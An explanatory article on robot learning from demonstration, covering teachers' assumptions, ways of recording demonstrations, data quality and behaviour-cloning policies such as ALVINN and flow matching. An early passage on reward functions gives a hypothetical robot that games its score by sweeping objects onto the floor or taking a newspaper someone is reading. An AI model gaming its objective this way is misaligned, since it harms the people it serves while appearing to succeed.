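# Robot learning from demonstration: how teachers' examples shape what robots learn, and where demonstration fails

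## What learning from demonstration is and what it assumes about the teacher

Learning from demonstration is a way of teaching a robot a skill by showing it examples. A teacher, usually a person, performs a task while a computer records what happens, and a learning program turns the recordings into a rule the robot acts on. The method has several other names, including imitation learning and programming by demonstration, and Chernova (2009) complained in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* that researchers use these names inconsistently.

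In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz (2014) imagine the first day of a household robot that has to clear and clean rooms. Its owner puts it in the kitchen and presses a Clean button, as one would on a robot vacuum cleaner. A vacuum cleaner needs little more than a flat floor, which most houses have, but the kitchen robot has to load the dishwasher, throw out the rubbish and put clean things where this household keeps them. It also has to follow house rules, such as keeping the red-handled knife out of the dishwasher because it will rust. No manufacturer can know about the knife, so someone in the house has to teach the robot.

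In 2014 Chernova and Thomaz thought that nobody would be able to buy such a robot for the foreseeable future. The first ones are now at work, with mixed results. The San Francisco company Gatsby has charged $150 a visit for apartment cleaning by humanoid robot since May 2026 (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*). In September Figure AI sent robots running its control model Helix 2.5 into 30 San Francisco homes that were new to them (Bernard, 2026, *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*). Hart reports a success rate of 56% across all tasks, 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys.

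### Why show a robot the task

The traditional way to get a robot to do something is to write out its movements. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* that this takes coding skill and a good deal of time. Motion-planning software can work out the small movements, but the user still has to supply the goal locations and the points to pass through, and do so again when the surroundings change. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) judge explicit programming efficient in structured, predictable places. A factory can be like that, but a kitchen has too many possible arrangements for anyone to write an instruction for each. Ten objects that can each lie in any of twenty places already make about ten trillion (20¹⁰).

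The alternative is to specify only what counts as success and leave the movements open. The programmer writes a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score, and the robot searches for behaviour that scores well. The score is hard to write. Suppose the robot earns a point for every object it removes from the table. It can earn every point by sweeping everything onto the floor. If a penalty for breakages is added, the robot may instead take away a newspaper that someone is still reading. Each repair adds a term to the reward function, and the owner usually learns which term was missing after something has gone wrong.

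People can often do things whose purpose they can't put into a formula. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Parr adds that the reason to infer an objective from behaviour is much less obvious in finance, where costs and rewards are real quantities that anyone can look up. Ravichandar and colleagues argue that demonstration is most attractive when people can show the right behaviour but can neither script it nor easily define it as a reward. Clearing a kitchen is a good example.

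Psiris and colleagues note that learning methods typically need large datasets and often a lot of computation, and somebody has to produce the data. Chernova and Thomaz add that teachers can be trained experts as well as amateurs at home. Engineers use experts' demonstrations when the physics of a machine is too poorly understood for anyone to program a controller directly.

### The terms and the notation

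A *state* is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including where every plate and person is, how full the mug is, and whether the dishwasher is running. The robot never has all of this information, only an *observation*, which is whatever its sensors deliver. For the robot arm in *Tether* (2026), an observation is two camera images, one from the left and one from the right. A mug hidden from both cameras would be part of the state but not the observation. An *action* is a command the robot can execute. In *Tether*, each action gives a position and orientation for the gripper and tells it to open or close.

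A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action. Transitions are partly random, since the same grip may hold a wet mug one time and let it slip the next. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the teacher's actions in them, although some recordings include only the situations.

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, put these ideas into one framework. The notation, as dsdwiki's *A summary of "A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration"* gives it, runs as follows:

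- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- Z is the set of observations, and a function M: S → Z turns each state into what the learner sees of it. If the sensors miss nothing, M changes nothing and z = s.
- π: Z → A is the policy. It takes an observation and returns an action.
- dⱼ = {(zⱼⁱ, aⱼⁱ)} is demonstration number j, a list of observation-action pairs in which i counts the steps. D is the set of all the demonstrations.

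The policy takes observations, not states, as its input. If the teacher can see the mug behind the cereal box and the robot can't, the recording contains a reach towards nothing, as far as the robot's cameras go. A shortened recording of one mug going into the dishwasher might look like this:

| Step i | Observation z | Action a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mug on the table, open gripper above it | Lower the gripper to the handle |
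| 1 | Open gripper around the handle | Close the gripper |
| 2 | Mug in the gripper, dishwasher open | Move to the upper rack |
| 3 | Mug just above the upper rack | Open the gripper |

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such a table is filled. At each step, the teacher looks at the state, chooses an action and makes the robot carry it out, and the computer stores the state and action as a pair. Some methods then pool the pairs from all the demonstrations and ignore which demonstration each came from.

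The table has no column for reward. In the notation a reward function R(s) gives each state a score, and the value of a policy is the total score it can expect to collect, with later scores counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point now. The teacher may well have such a score in mind, but the recording holds only what the teacher did.

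Argall and colleagues divide learning from demonstration into gathering examples and deriving a policy from them. When examples are gathered, the record mapping concerns whether the recording contains exactly what the teacher saw and did, and the embodiment mapping concerns whether the robot could itself see and do what was recorded. For example, when a person clears the table by hand, the recording shows finger movements, but the robot may have a two-pronged gripper.

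The framework has three methods for deriving the policy, which Chernova describes in more detail. A program can directly approximate the mapping from observations to actions. It can learn a model of the transitions and compute a policy from that model and a reward function, which a person writes or another program infers. Or it can learn what must be true before each action and what is true after it, so that planning software can put actions in order. For example, the rack must be out before the mug goes in.

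All three have to generalise from demonstrations that cover only a small sample of states, because the teacher can't show the right action in every state.

### Actions or goals

A robot can learn the teacher's actions or the goal behind them from a demonstration. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what the teacher did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the goal as a reward function that would explain the teacher's actions. Copied actions stay useful in a new scene only as far as it resembles the recorded ones. A goal still applies in the new scene, but the robot has to work out how to reach it.

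Suppose the family moves the dishwasher to the opposite wall. A policy that learned "with a mug in the gripper, turn left" would now carry mugs to the bin. A robot with the goal "mugs end up in the upper rack" would need a new route, and could find one if it had a decent model of its own movements and of the kitchen.

In an early experiment on a real robot, reported in *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), a humanlike arm had to swing up a pendulum after watching a demonstration. Simply mimicking the demonstrated motions was not enough. The arm succeeded when it learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, then computed a policy from the two. The experiment shows that copying can fail even with a good example, but with only one arm and one task, it gives little indication of how often.

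However, a recording rarely identifies a single goal. The mug demonstration in the table above fits "empty the table", "mugs go in the upper rack" and "keep that mug away from the cat". To choose among them, a program has to assume something about how the teacher's behaviour relates to what the teacher wants.

### Three claims about the teacher

Chernova and Thomaz write that all work in the field assumes a human teacher "who demonstrates execution of a desired behavior". The phrase leaves open who desires it. Normally everyone takes the answer to be the same for the teacher, the robot's owner and the robot's designer, so that the demonstrations serve the objective the learner is meant to serve. This is the shared-objective assumption, and it bundles together three claims that can fail separately:

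1. The teacher acts well by the objective the robot is to serve.
2. The teacher acts as if no learner were watching.
3. The owner will use the robot for that same objective.

Parr explicitly lists the claim of good performance, that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, among the premises of learning from observed behaviour. In the notation above, no policy has a much higher value than the teacher's under the robot's own reward function. If a man has always put bowls in the dishwasher facing up, so that they come out full of grey water, a robot that copies him will do the same. A robot that instead infers his goal, assuming he is good at getting what he wants, would naturally conclude that he wants bowls of grey water.

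A less often stated assumption is that the teacher ignores the learner. According to Chernova, methods in which robots learn by watching a person assume that the teacher shows the task best through "independent and uninhibited execution". But a parent teaching a child to clear the table goes slowly, lifts each plate higher than necessary, stops to point at the rack and leaves the last plate for the child to carry. A robot that copied this demonstration would learn to work slowly and leave one plate behind, and a robot that inferred goals might conclude that one plate belongs on the table. Being watched can also make people more thorough than usual, as when a cleaner notices the camera and wipes behind the taps after months of skipping them.

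Such departures can sometimes help the learner. The parent's performance may teach better than an ordinary demonstration would, even though adults don't usually clear tables that way. Assistance games are models in which the human's reward function scores both the human and the robot, but only the human knows that function. This gives the teacher a reason to perform in this way.

In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2014) seek better policies "for the same task that the agents are trying to solve", but a robot may later be used for a different one. Suppose a hotel housekeeper demonstrates how to clear a room after checkout. Everything the guest left on the desk goes into the bin or to lost property, which is right for a hotel. The manufacturer then sells the robot to a family, and it clears the desk of somebody writing a dissertation.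 The housekeeper did the job well and behaved as usual, but the reward function learned from the demonstration is wrong for the home. The transitions still carry over, because glasses and duvets respond to a gripper in the same way in both buildings.

### Teachers who can't and teachers who won't

The assumption that the teacher performs well can fail for two different reasons. The man with the bowls wants clean dishes but doesn't know how to get them. A teenager who has to tidy up before going out, and who pushes the toys under the bed, knows where they belong but wants the floor to look clear as quickly as possible, and does very well by that objective. Researchers tend to group the two problems together. Argall, Sauser and colleagues (2010), in *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction*, for example, list a "suboptimal demonstrator" among the weaknesses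 of the method, next to sparse data. The label fits both the man and the teenager, but what helps with one problem may not help with the other.

If a teacher is incompetent, one can train them, find a better teacher, or collect more demonstrations. More demonstrations help because independent errors partly cancel. If each teacher misses the right spot for the fruit bowl by about 8 centimetres in a random direction, the average over sixteen teachers misses it by about 2. Chernova traces inconsistent demonstrations to human error and noise, but also to situations where several actions are equally good. In those situations, the learner should keep the choice open instead of averaging. *Survey: Robot Programming by Demonstration* points out that even bad examples help, because they rule out part of what the robot would otherwise have to search. They help only if someone has marked them as bad.

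A robot that learns only from demonstrations is limited by its teacher's abilities, so Ravichandar and colleagues suggest adding methods that let it explore for itself. But someone has to score what the robot tries. The man with the bowls could do this because he can tell a clean bowl from a dirty one, whereas the teenager would give full marks to a robot that left toys under the bed.

More data doesn't help when teachers have goals other than demonstrating the task well. If hired teachers all set the fruit bowl down at the near end of the table because it saves them a walk, the average of their recordings will put it there too, whether there are sixteen recordings or sixteen thousand. The remedies are mostly outside the learning program: paying for a different result, having someone else inspect the room, or working out what the teacher wants and allowing for it when interpreting the recordings.

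In practice, it is hard to tell whether a bad demonstration comes from a teacher's mistaken belief or from a competing goal. A widespread misconception about bowls produces the same consistent pattern in the data as a widespread wish to get home early. Toys under a bed look the same on video whether the teacher was confused about where they go or in a hurry. Showing the teacher the finished room and offering a correction gives some evidence, since a teacher who wanted the room tidy has every reason to accept it. But a teacher who benefits from the bad demonstration may also accept the correction, then go back to the old way when no one is checking.

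## Collecting demonstrations

Even a willing teacher who knows the task has to demonstrate it in a form the robot can use. The teacher's body and senses differ from the robot's, and working out which robot movements match the teacher's is called the correspondence problem.

A teacher's demonstration reaches the robot in two steps, the record mapping and the embodiment mapping. The record mapping turns the teacher's actions into data and can lose information. A camera, for example, films fingers closing on a glass but not how hard they squeeze. The embodiment mapping turns that data into actions for the robot's own body, which may be unable to perform them. A glove with force sensors could record the squeeze of all five fingers, but a two-pronged gripper would have no counterpart for three of them.

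If teachers act through the robot's body, the robot has already made every movement in the recording. If they use their own hands, they work more naturally and need no robot, but someone has to convert the recording afterwards. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the computer records | What is missing | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | Joint positions from the robot's own sensors | Motor commands, contact forces, a clear camera view | A robot, physical effort, usually a replay |
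| Teleoperation | Commands, robot state, camera images | Usually the teacher's sense of touch | A robot and an operator for every hour |
| Hand-held gripper | The gripper's path and the view from its camera | The arm's joint positions | A portable device, and conversion to the robot |
| Worn camera | First-person video, often with hand and head positions | Robot actions, contact forces | A headset or camera, and more conversion |
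| Ordinary video | Images | Depth, forces, robot actions | Little to obtain, a lot to filter and convert |

### Recording with the robot

In hand guiding, also known as kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the motors cancel its weight. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared hand guiding with using a joystick and with gesturing in front of a hand tracker. Eight people taught three tasks, and the researchers replayed the recordings on the robot. The table gives the average length of a demonstration and the share of replays that succeeded.

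| Task | Hand guiding | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a peg into a bowl | 17 s, 88% | 26 s, 99% | 38 s, 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
| Wrap a cable | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

Hand guiding was clearly the fastest. It also had higher replay success than the joystick on the two harder tasks, but with only eight teachers, a difference that small could be due to chance.

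A replay only tests whether the robot can repeat one recording. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, went further and trained policies on the data. With hand guiding they first had to recover the actions, because the motors are passive while the teacher moves the arm and there are no commands to record. They put the objects back, replayed the recording and computed each action as

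aₜ = pₜ(demo) − pₜ

where pₜ(demo) is the gripper's recorded position and orientation at time t and pₜ is its actual one during the replay. The replay also gives the cameras a view without the teacher's arm in the way.

Hand guiding can fail when the robot has to push. If a teacher guides the arm to press the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser, the recording contains how far down the gripper went but not the force applied. On replay the arm aims for the same depth, but the pump's resistance may stop it short. Li and colleagues used 100 recordings per method and task, all from one demonstrator. Hand guiding gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing the pump. The 12 students in their user study generally found hand guiding more intuitive than teleoperation, but most would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection because moving the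 arm by hand is tiring and the replays take time.

In teleoperation, the teacher drives the robot using controls such as a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. The computer records the teacher's commands directly, so nobody has to reconstruct them. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) considers expense the biggest drawback, since collecting the data occupies both a robot and a person, and believes only a fraction of the data is useful for training. Hardware and safety limits also keep most teleoperation in laboratories, as Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*.

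Cheap controls can make demonstrations much slower to collect. In *DexDirect* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues asked ten beginners to complete five tasks with a many-jointed robot hand as often as they could in a few minutes. A webcam tracked their fingers in every condition, and only the control of the arm varied. Guiding the arm by hand produced 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as tracking a smartphone, and 17.2 times as many as tracking the teacher's arm by camera. With camera tracking, nobody could type the three letters "bot". Using a second arm as a controller is more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that it nearly doubles the hardware.

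Lack of touch feedback also slows the collection of good demonstrations. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembling gears through a virtual-reality headset took 75 minutes to make 100 attempts, 85 of which succeeded. With force and touch readings on display, the operator took 65 minutes and succeeded 93 times. The number of good demonstrations an hour rose from 68 to 86.

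The controls also leave traces in the data. Li and colleagues write the recorded pairs of state s and action a as

(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here π_H is the policy the teacher has in mind, ρ is how the world responds to actions, and φₓ is how control device x changes the teacher's intended actions. Joysticks, for example, make it easy to move in straight lines. A robot that copies joystick demonstrations will tend to move that way too, and a program that infers goals could attribute the straight lines to the teacher's preferences.

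### Recording without the robot

A hand-held gripper resembles the robot's, including the mounted camera, so its pictures look much like those the robot will see. People can take it into any kitchen. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, explain that the gripper's motion can still be recorded outside the laboratory, but the arm's joint positions cannot, because there is no arm. A person may therefore move the gripper faster than the robot could, or reach round a tap at an angle the robot's elbow can't manage. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating whether the robot could carry out a motion and giving the teacher feedback.

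Such devices can preserve touch. The one in *A Visuo-Tactile Data Collection System with Haptic Feedback for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (2026) lets the operator move the jaws directly with the fingers while sensors record the contact, and has a button for marking critical moments. However, a camera on the gripper captures little of the room. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HoMMI*, added a worn camera for a wider view, but found that this created a substantial new gap between human and robot in both what they see and how they move.

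A worn camera on its own leaves the teacher's hands free. In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Apple's Vision Pro headset to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces, and tracked every joint of each hand. A year and a half later, *HumanCOIN* (2026) offered 12,500 hours, about fifteen times as much. *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that head-worn video also captures how people move to see better. For example, people peer round an obstacle before they reach behind it, but a robot can use this behavior only if its camera can move.

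The savings come mainly from not needing a robot, and less from speed. For *DexMV* (2021), researchers needed about 60 minutes to film 100 demonstrations of roughly ten seconds each. That isn't dramatically faster than the gear assembly above, although the tasks are too different to compare closely.

### From human video to robot movements

Ordinary video is the hardest case, because nobody has measured anything. Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026), in *Do as I Do*, start with colour video from a single camera, including clips from the internet, and turn it into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints:

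1. One program tracks the person's hand, and another builds a three-dimensional model of the object from a single frame.
2. For each later frame, the software keeps the object's shape fixed and generates several candidate positions, favouring those close to the previous one. It then groups the candidates and picks a position on which many of them agree.
3. The software scales the object's path to fit the hand. With one camera, a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away.
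4. In a physics simulator, the software tests many slightly different command sequences for the robot hand and refines those that make the object follow the reconstructed path.

The first three steps fill gaps in the recording. The simulator transfers the motion to the robot and supplies forces, which the video lacks. If the software only copied the finger positions, the robot's fingers might slide off the object or pass through it.

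Paliwal and colleagues raised the success rate of this transfer on 655 reconstructed clips to 71%, from 25% with the best earlier method. Most of the gain came from holding the simulated object still at the beginning, so that the robot hand could grip it properly before carrying it. But the standard for success is loose, since the object may be off by almost 10 centimetres on average, which is enough to miss a dishwasher rack. The researchers also ran ten of the movements on a real robot, after aligning the starting positions by hand.

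The internet holds less usable material than its size suggests. Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that others had already filtered for hands touching objects. Only 187 showed meaningful handling, and 83, or 4%, passed all the checks. The method also assumes rigid objects and reconstructs nothing else in the scene, so it can't yet handle laundry or cupboard doors. Playing back a movement is also easier than training a policy that works in new situations. *EgoMatrix* (2026), a similar system for two-handed tasks, likewise replayed its results on real arms but leaves their value for policy training to future work.

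In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained policies by treating people as one more type of robot. They used π0.5, the company's vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Data collectors wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist. Software located 17 points on each hand, and the team used a position computed from the palm, middle finger and ring finger in place of the gripper's position. Because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand is open, the model learned only from robot data when to open and close the gripper.

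The team recorded 14 hours of human data and mixed it in equal parts with robot data from the most similar task. Success at tidying a spice rack, in a kitchen that appeared only in the human data, rose from 32% to 71%. For a dresser in an unfamiliar home, it rose from 25% to 50%. Robot operators had only packed eggs into cartons, while the people in the videos sorted them by colour. The robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Clearing a table of new objects improved least, from 53% to 63%.

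The human recordings didn't help when Kareer and colleagues started from a network with no robot pretraining, or one pretrained on a quarter of the usual variety of robot data. The recordings can replace robot demonstrations of a new task, but only after someone has collected robot demonstrations of many other tasks.

### How many demonstrations a robot needs

A robot can learn a single task in familiar surroundings from surprisingly few demonstrations. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation* (2017), less than 30 minutes of demonstrations was enough for each task. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found that a similar amount was enough for a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket and leave two red ones alone. Cowling trained four policies on between 12 and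 200 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, and scored a total of 1,340 attempts. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learn the task from scratch, and the other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are pretrained vision-language-action models (VLAs).

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
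| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations. From 100 demonstrations onwards, or just under half an hour of recording, π0.5 had no measurable advantage over ACT. The results also depended on how Cowling adapted π0.5. The figures in the table come from retraining the whole part of the network that produces actions. A method that trained far fewer weights, equal in number to 0.07% of the model's total, succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts.

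The flat or falling numbers in the lower rows could mean that more data had stopped helping, or that the training was too short to use it. Every policy trained for the same number of steps, so a policy with 200 demonstrations saw each frame about a seventeenth as often as one with 12. With 40 attempts per entry, differences of less than about 25 percentage points could also be noise.

Demonstrations cost more in a factory because the robot, parts and fixtures all have to be available at once, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains in *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026). BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics therefore tested whether video could replace some of them. In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick soft foam covers out of a bin and place them in a row of slots. Their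 model succeeded in 45% of 40 trials after one hour of teleoperated demonstrations, 77.5% of 40 after two hours and 95% after eight. Success then levelled off, with 92.5% after 32 hours. By comparison, the model π0.5 succeeded in 2.5% of trials after one hour and 82.5% after 32.

The model trained on far more than those two hours. Its pretraining began with millions of hours of general video, then added 218.9 hours of video from teleoperated robots and 76.8 hours from people wearing cameras on their wrists and torso. The teleoperation video included the foam-cover task, so the model had already trained on video of the task before it received two hours of video with the matching actions. Chisari and colleagues did not report a version without the worn-camera footage, so nobody can say how much it contributed. The experiment is good evidence that video reduces the need for recorded actions,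 but weak evidence about tasks the model has never seen.

### What makes a set of demonstrations good

A good set of demonstrations covers the situations that the robot will meet. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Cowling cites, found that performance in new settings improves as a rough power law in the number of training environments and objects, and that this variety matters more than the number of demonstrations in each. A few demonstrations in each of fifty kitchens should therefore prepare a robot for a new kitchen better than hundreds in one. The spice-rack result also suggests that coverage matters, since three hours of human data about the right kitchen more than doubled the success rate. Cowling's ball, by contrast, always lay within the area that the demonstrations had covered, so ACT's 37 out of 40 is weak evidence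 of how well it would cope with a different table.

Recoveries are the parts of a demonstration where something goes wrong and the teacher corrects it, for example by picking up a dropped mug. Ye and colleagues list failure and recovery data among the kinds that remain scarce. The usual way of collecting demonstrations contributes to this scarcity. Li and colleagues asked the students for successful demonstrations, and in the study by Vanc and colleagues, a teacher's repeated attempt replaced the earlier one. There is a reason to prefer clean demonstrations, since Vanc and colleagues found that recordings full of hesitation and repeated reorientation were less likely to replay successfully.

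For policies, though, the ability to recover from mistakes can determine whether they succeed. Cowling trained two copies of Diffusion Policy on the same 100 demonstrations, with different random starting points. Both nearly always missed the ball with their first grasp. One often got to it later in the attempt and succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while the other rarely did and succeeded in none of 20. Since both had the same demonstrations, this doesn't establish that recorded recoveries would have helped the weaker copy. A direct test would train the same policy with and without recorded recoveries. Interventions, where a person takes over from a robot that is going wrong, are one way to record them.

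Consistency means that teachers do similar things in similar situations. Li and colleagues measure its opposite, action variance:

ActionVariance(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (a − ā)²

The sum runs over all |D| recorded steps, and ā is the average action in the K recorded states most similar to the current one. Suppose one teacher steers the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and another steers it 10 centimetres to the right. The average is 0 and each teacher is 10 centimetres from it, so the variance is 100. A policy that learned the average would hit the vase. If both teachers steered 10 centimetres to the left, the variance would be 0.

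In the experiments by Li and colleagues, hand guiding gave more consistent actions and teleoperation covered more varied states. Both properties were associated with better data, and mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations into teleoperated ones improved performance by 20% on average over either kind alone. But one person gave all the training demonstrations, so the experiments compared consistency across devices rather than across teachers. The evidence on differences between teachers is indirect. When the eight people in the study by Vanc and colleagues wrapped the cable, the length of their demonstrations had a standard deviation of 5 seconds with hand guiding and 38 seconds with gestures, which suggests that an awkward interface makes teachers differ more.

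A consistent habit in the demonstrations can also harm the learned policy. Cowling's only operator usually waited before moving, with a median pause of 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy learned to wait too, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. SmolVLA, which trained on the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200. This may be because these two policies predict about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so the correct prediction at the start of a typical demonstration was to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which reaches past the typical pause, and it always started. However, π0.5 never froze, even though it also predicts less than two seconds at a time.

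Automatic checks catch other kinds of fault. Ye and colleagues screened 10,208 hours of robot recordings for sudden jumps, extreme values, positions that contradict the joint angles, and commands that don't match the movement, and marked 135 hours for removal. These checks would not flag an arm that sits still while its operator gets ready, or one that smoothly pushes toys under a bed.

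## Training a robot to copy the teacher's actions

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from recorded demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the teacher's actions. It uses ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs that label photographs. The robot doesn't need a reward function, a model of its surroundings or any practice.

### From recordings to a policy

The procedure has four steps:

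1. The program pools the observation-action pairs from all the demonstrations. Fifty demonstrations of 200 steps each give 10,000 pairs.
2. The programmer chooses a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the teacher's action. For movements the usual choice is the squared distance ‖π(o) − a‖², where o is the observation and a the teacher's action. If the teacher moved the gripper 2.0 centimetres and the policy predicts 1.7, the loss is 0.09. For a policy that gives each possible action a probability, the usual choice is the log-loss, −log π(a | o). It is 0.22 if the policy gave the teacher's action a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gave 0.1.
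3. The program adjusts the weights of a neural network, a little at a time, so that the average loss over all the pairs falls. Researchers usually hold back some demonstrations to check the predictions on data outside the training set.
4. The robot runs the policy in a loop. The cameras deliver an observation, the policy returns an action, the motors execute it, and the cameras deliver the next observation.

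The loss measures only agreement with the teacher, so a policy that pushes toys under the bed exactly as the teenager did has a loss of zero. Even with a good teacher, a low loss doesn't guarantee success, because it is an average over situations the teacher was in. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a robot's wrong movement changes what it observes next and can lead it into situations the teacher was never in.

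A van at Carnegie Mellon University steered by this method in the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one extra number. These inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering units representing curves from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was 1.00 for the correct steering unit and fell to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for successive units on each side, so a small steering error produced a lower loss than a large one. On the road, the van took the curve whose unit had the highest value.

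Collecting enough real road pictures would have been a lot of work, so Pomerleau used a computer program as the teacher. It generated 1,200 artificial pictures and labelled each with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through them, the network came within two units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood on campus, in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues had spent many months designing a conventional system that drove about as well.

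An extra input to Pomerleau's network indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an output indicated the same for the current image. Since the answer rarely changes between images, the network could have scored well by copying the input to the output. To guard against this, Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training. Researchers now use the term causal confusion when a policy relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer.

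Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a human driver, but expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. The artificial roads had provided examples of this, since they showed the road from many positions and angles, each with the steering needed to return. A careful driver seldom leaves the lane and so records almost no examples of returning to it.

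### When two good answers average to a bad one

Pomerleau also reported trouble at forks in the road, where more than one direction is right. The trouble is worse for a policy trained on squared distance, as in the earlier example of the vase. If teachers pass it 10 centimetres to the left in half the recordings and 10 centimetres to the right in the other half, the average loss for predicting a position c is

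½(c − 10)² + ½(c + 10)² = c² + 100

The loss is 200 for either safe route but only 100 for c = 0, which sends the robot straight into the vase. More recordings of the same kind would only bring the trained policy closer to c = 0.

ALVINN's 45 steering units avoided averaging left and right, because a left unit and a right unit could both have high values while the units between them stayed low. But ALVINN chose a direction separately for each image, so at a fork it often switched back and forth between the two branches, and the van followed neither accurately. A policy therefore has to represent the options separately and also stick with one of them.

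Flow-matching policies keep them apart by building the action gradually out of random noise. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give the training procedure. The program takes a recorded action a, draws random noise z, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·z

The network is trained to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, given the mixture, t and the observation. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true directions. To act, the robot's program draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted directions in small steps until t reaches 1. Most of Pan and colleagues' experiments used nine steps.

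For the vase, suppose z is typically between −1 and 1. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, mixtures from the right-hand route are near +5 and those from the left-hand route are near −5. A mixture near +5 is very unlikely to have come from the left-hand route, so the best prediction there leads to +10. The network still averages, but only over the routes that are compatible with the half-finished action. Noise that starts slightly to the right ends at +10, and noise that starts slightly to the left ends at −10. Diffusion policies work similarly, by learning to remove noise from an action step by step.

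Vision-language-action models use the same techniques on a larger scale. The model π₀, for example, generates its movements by flow matching. Others divide the range of movement into numbered pieces, much as ALVINN did with its steering units, and predict one number after another, as a language model predicts words. The verbal instructions given to these models also remove some of the ambiguity, since "pass the vase on the left" specifies which side to take.

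The averaging argument is valid, but it explains little of why these policies work well. Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with plain squared-distance policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame. In Push-T, where the robot can push a T-shaped block from either side, every action they sampled at the point of symmetry went the same way. They also averaged 64 sampled actions before each move, which would badly hurt a policy that was choosing between two routes, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on the tool task.

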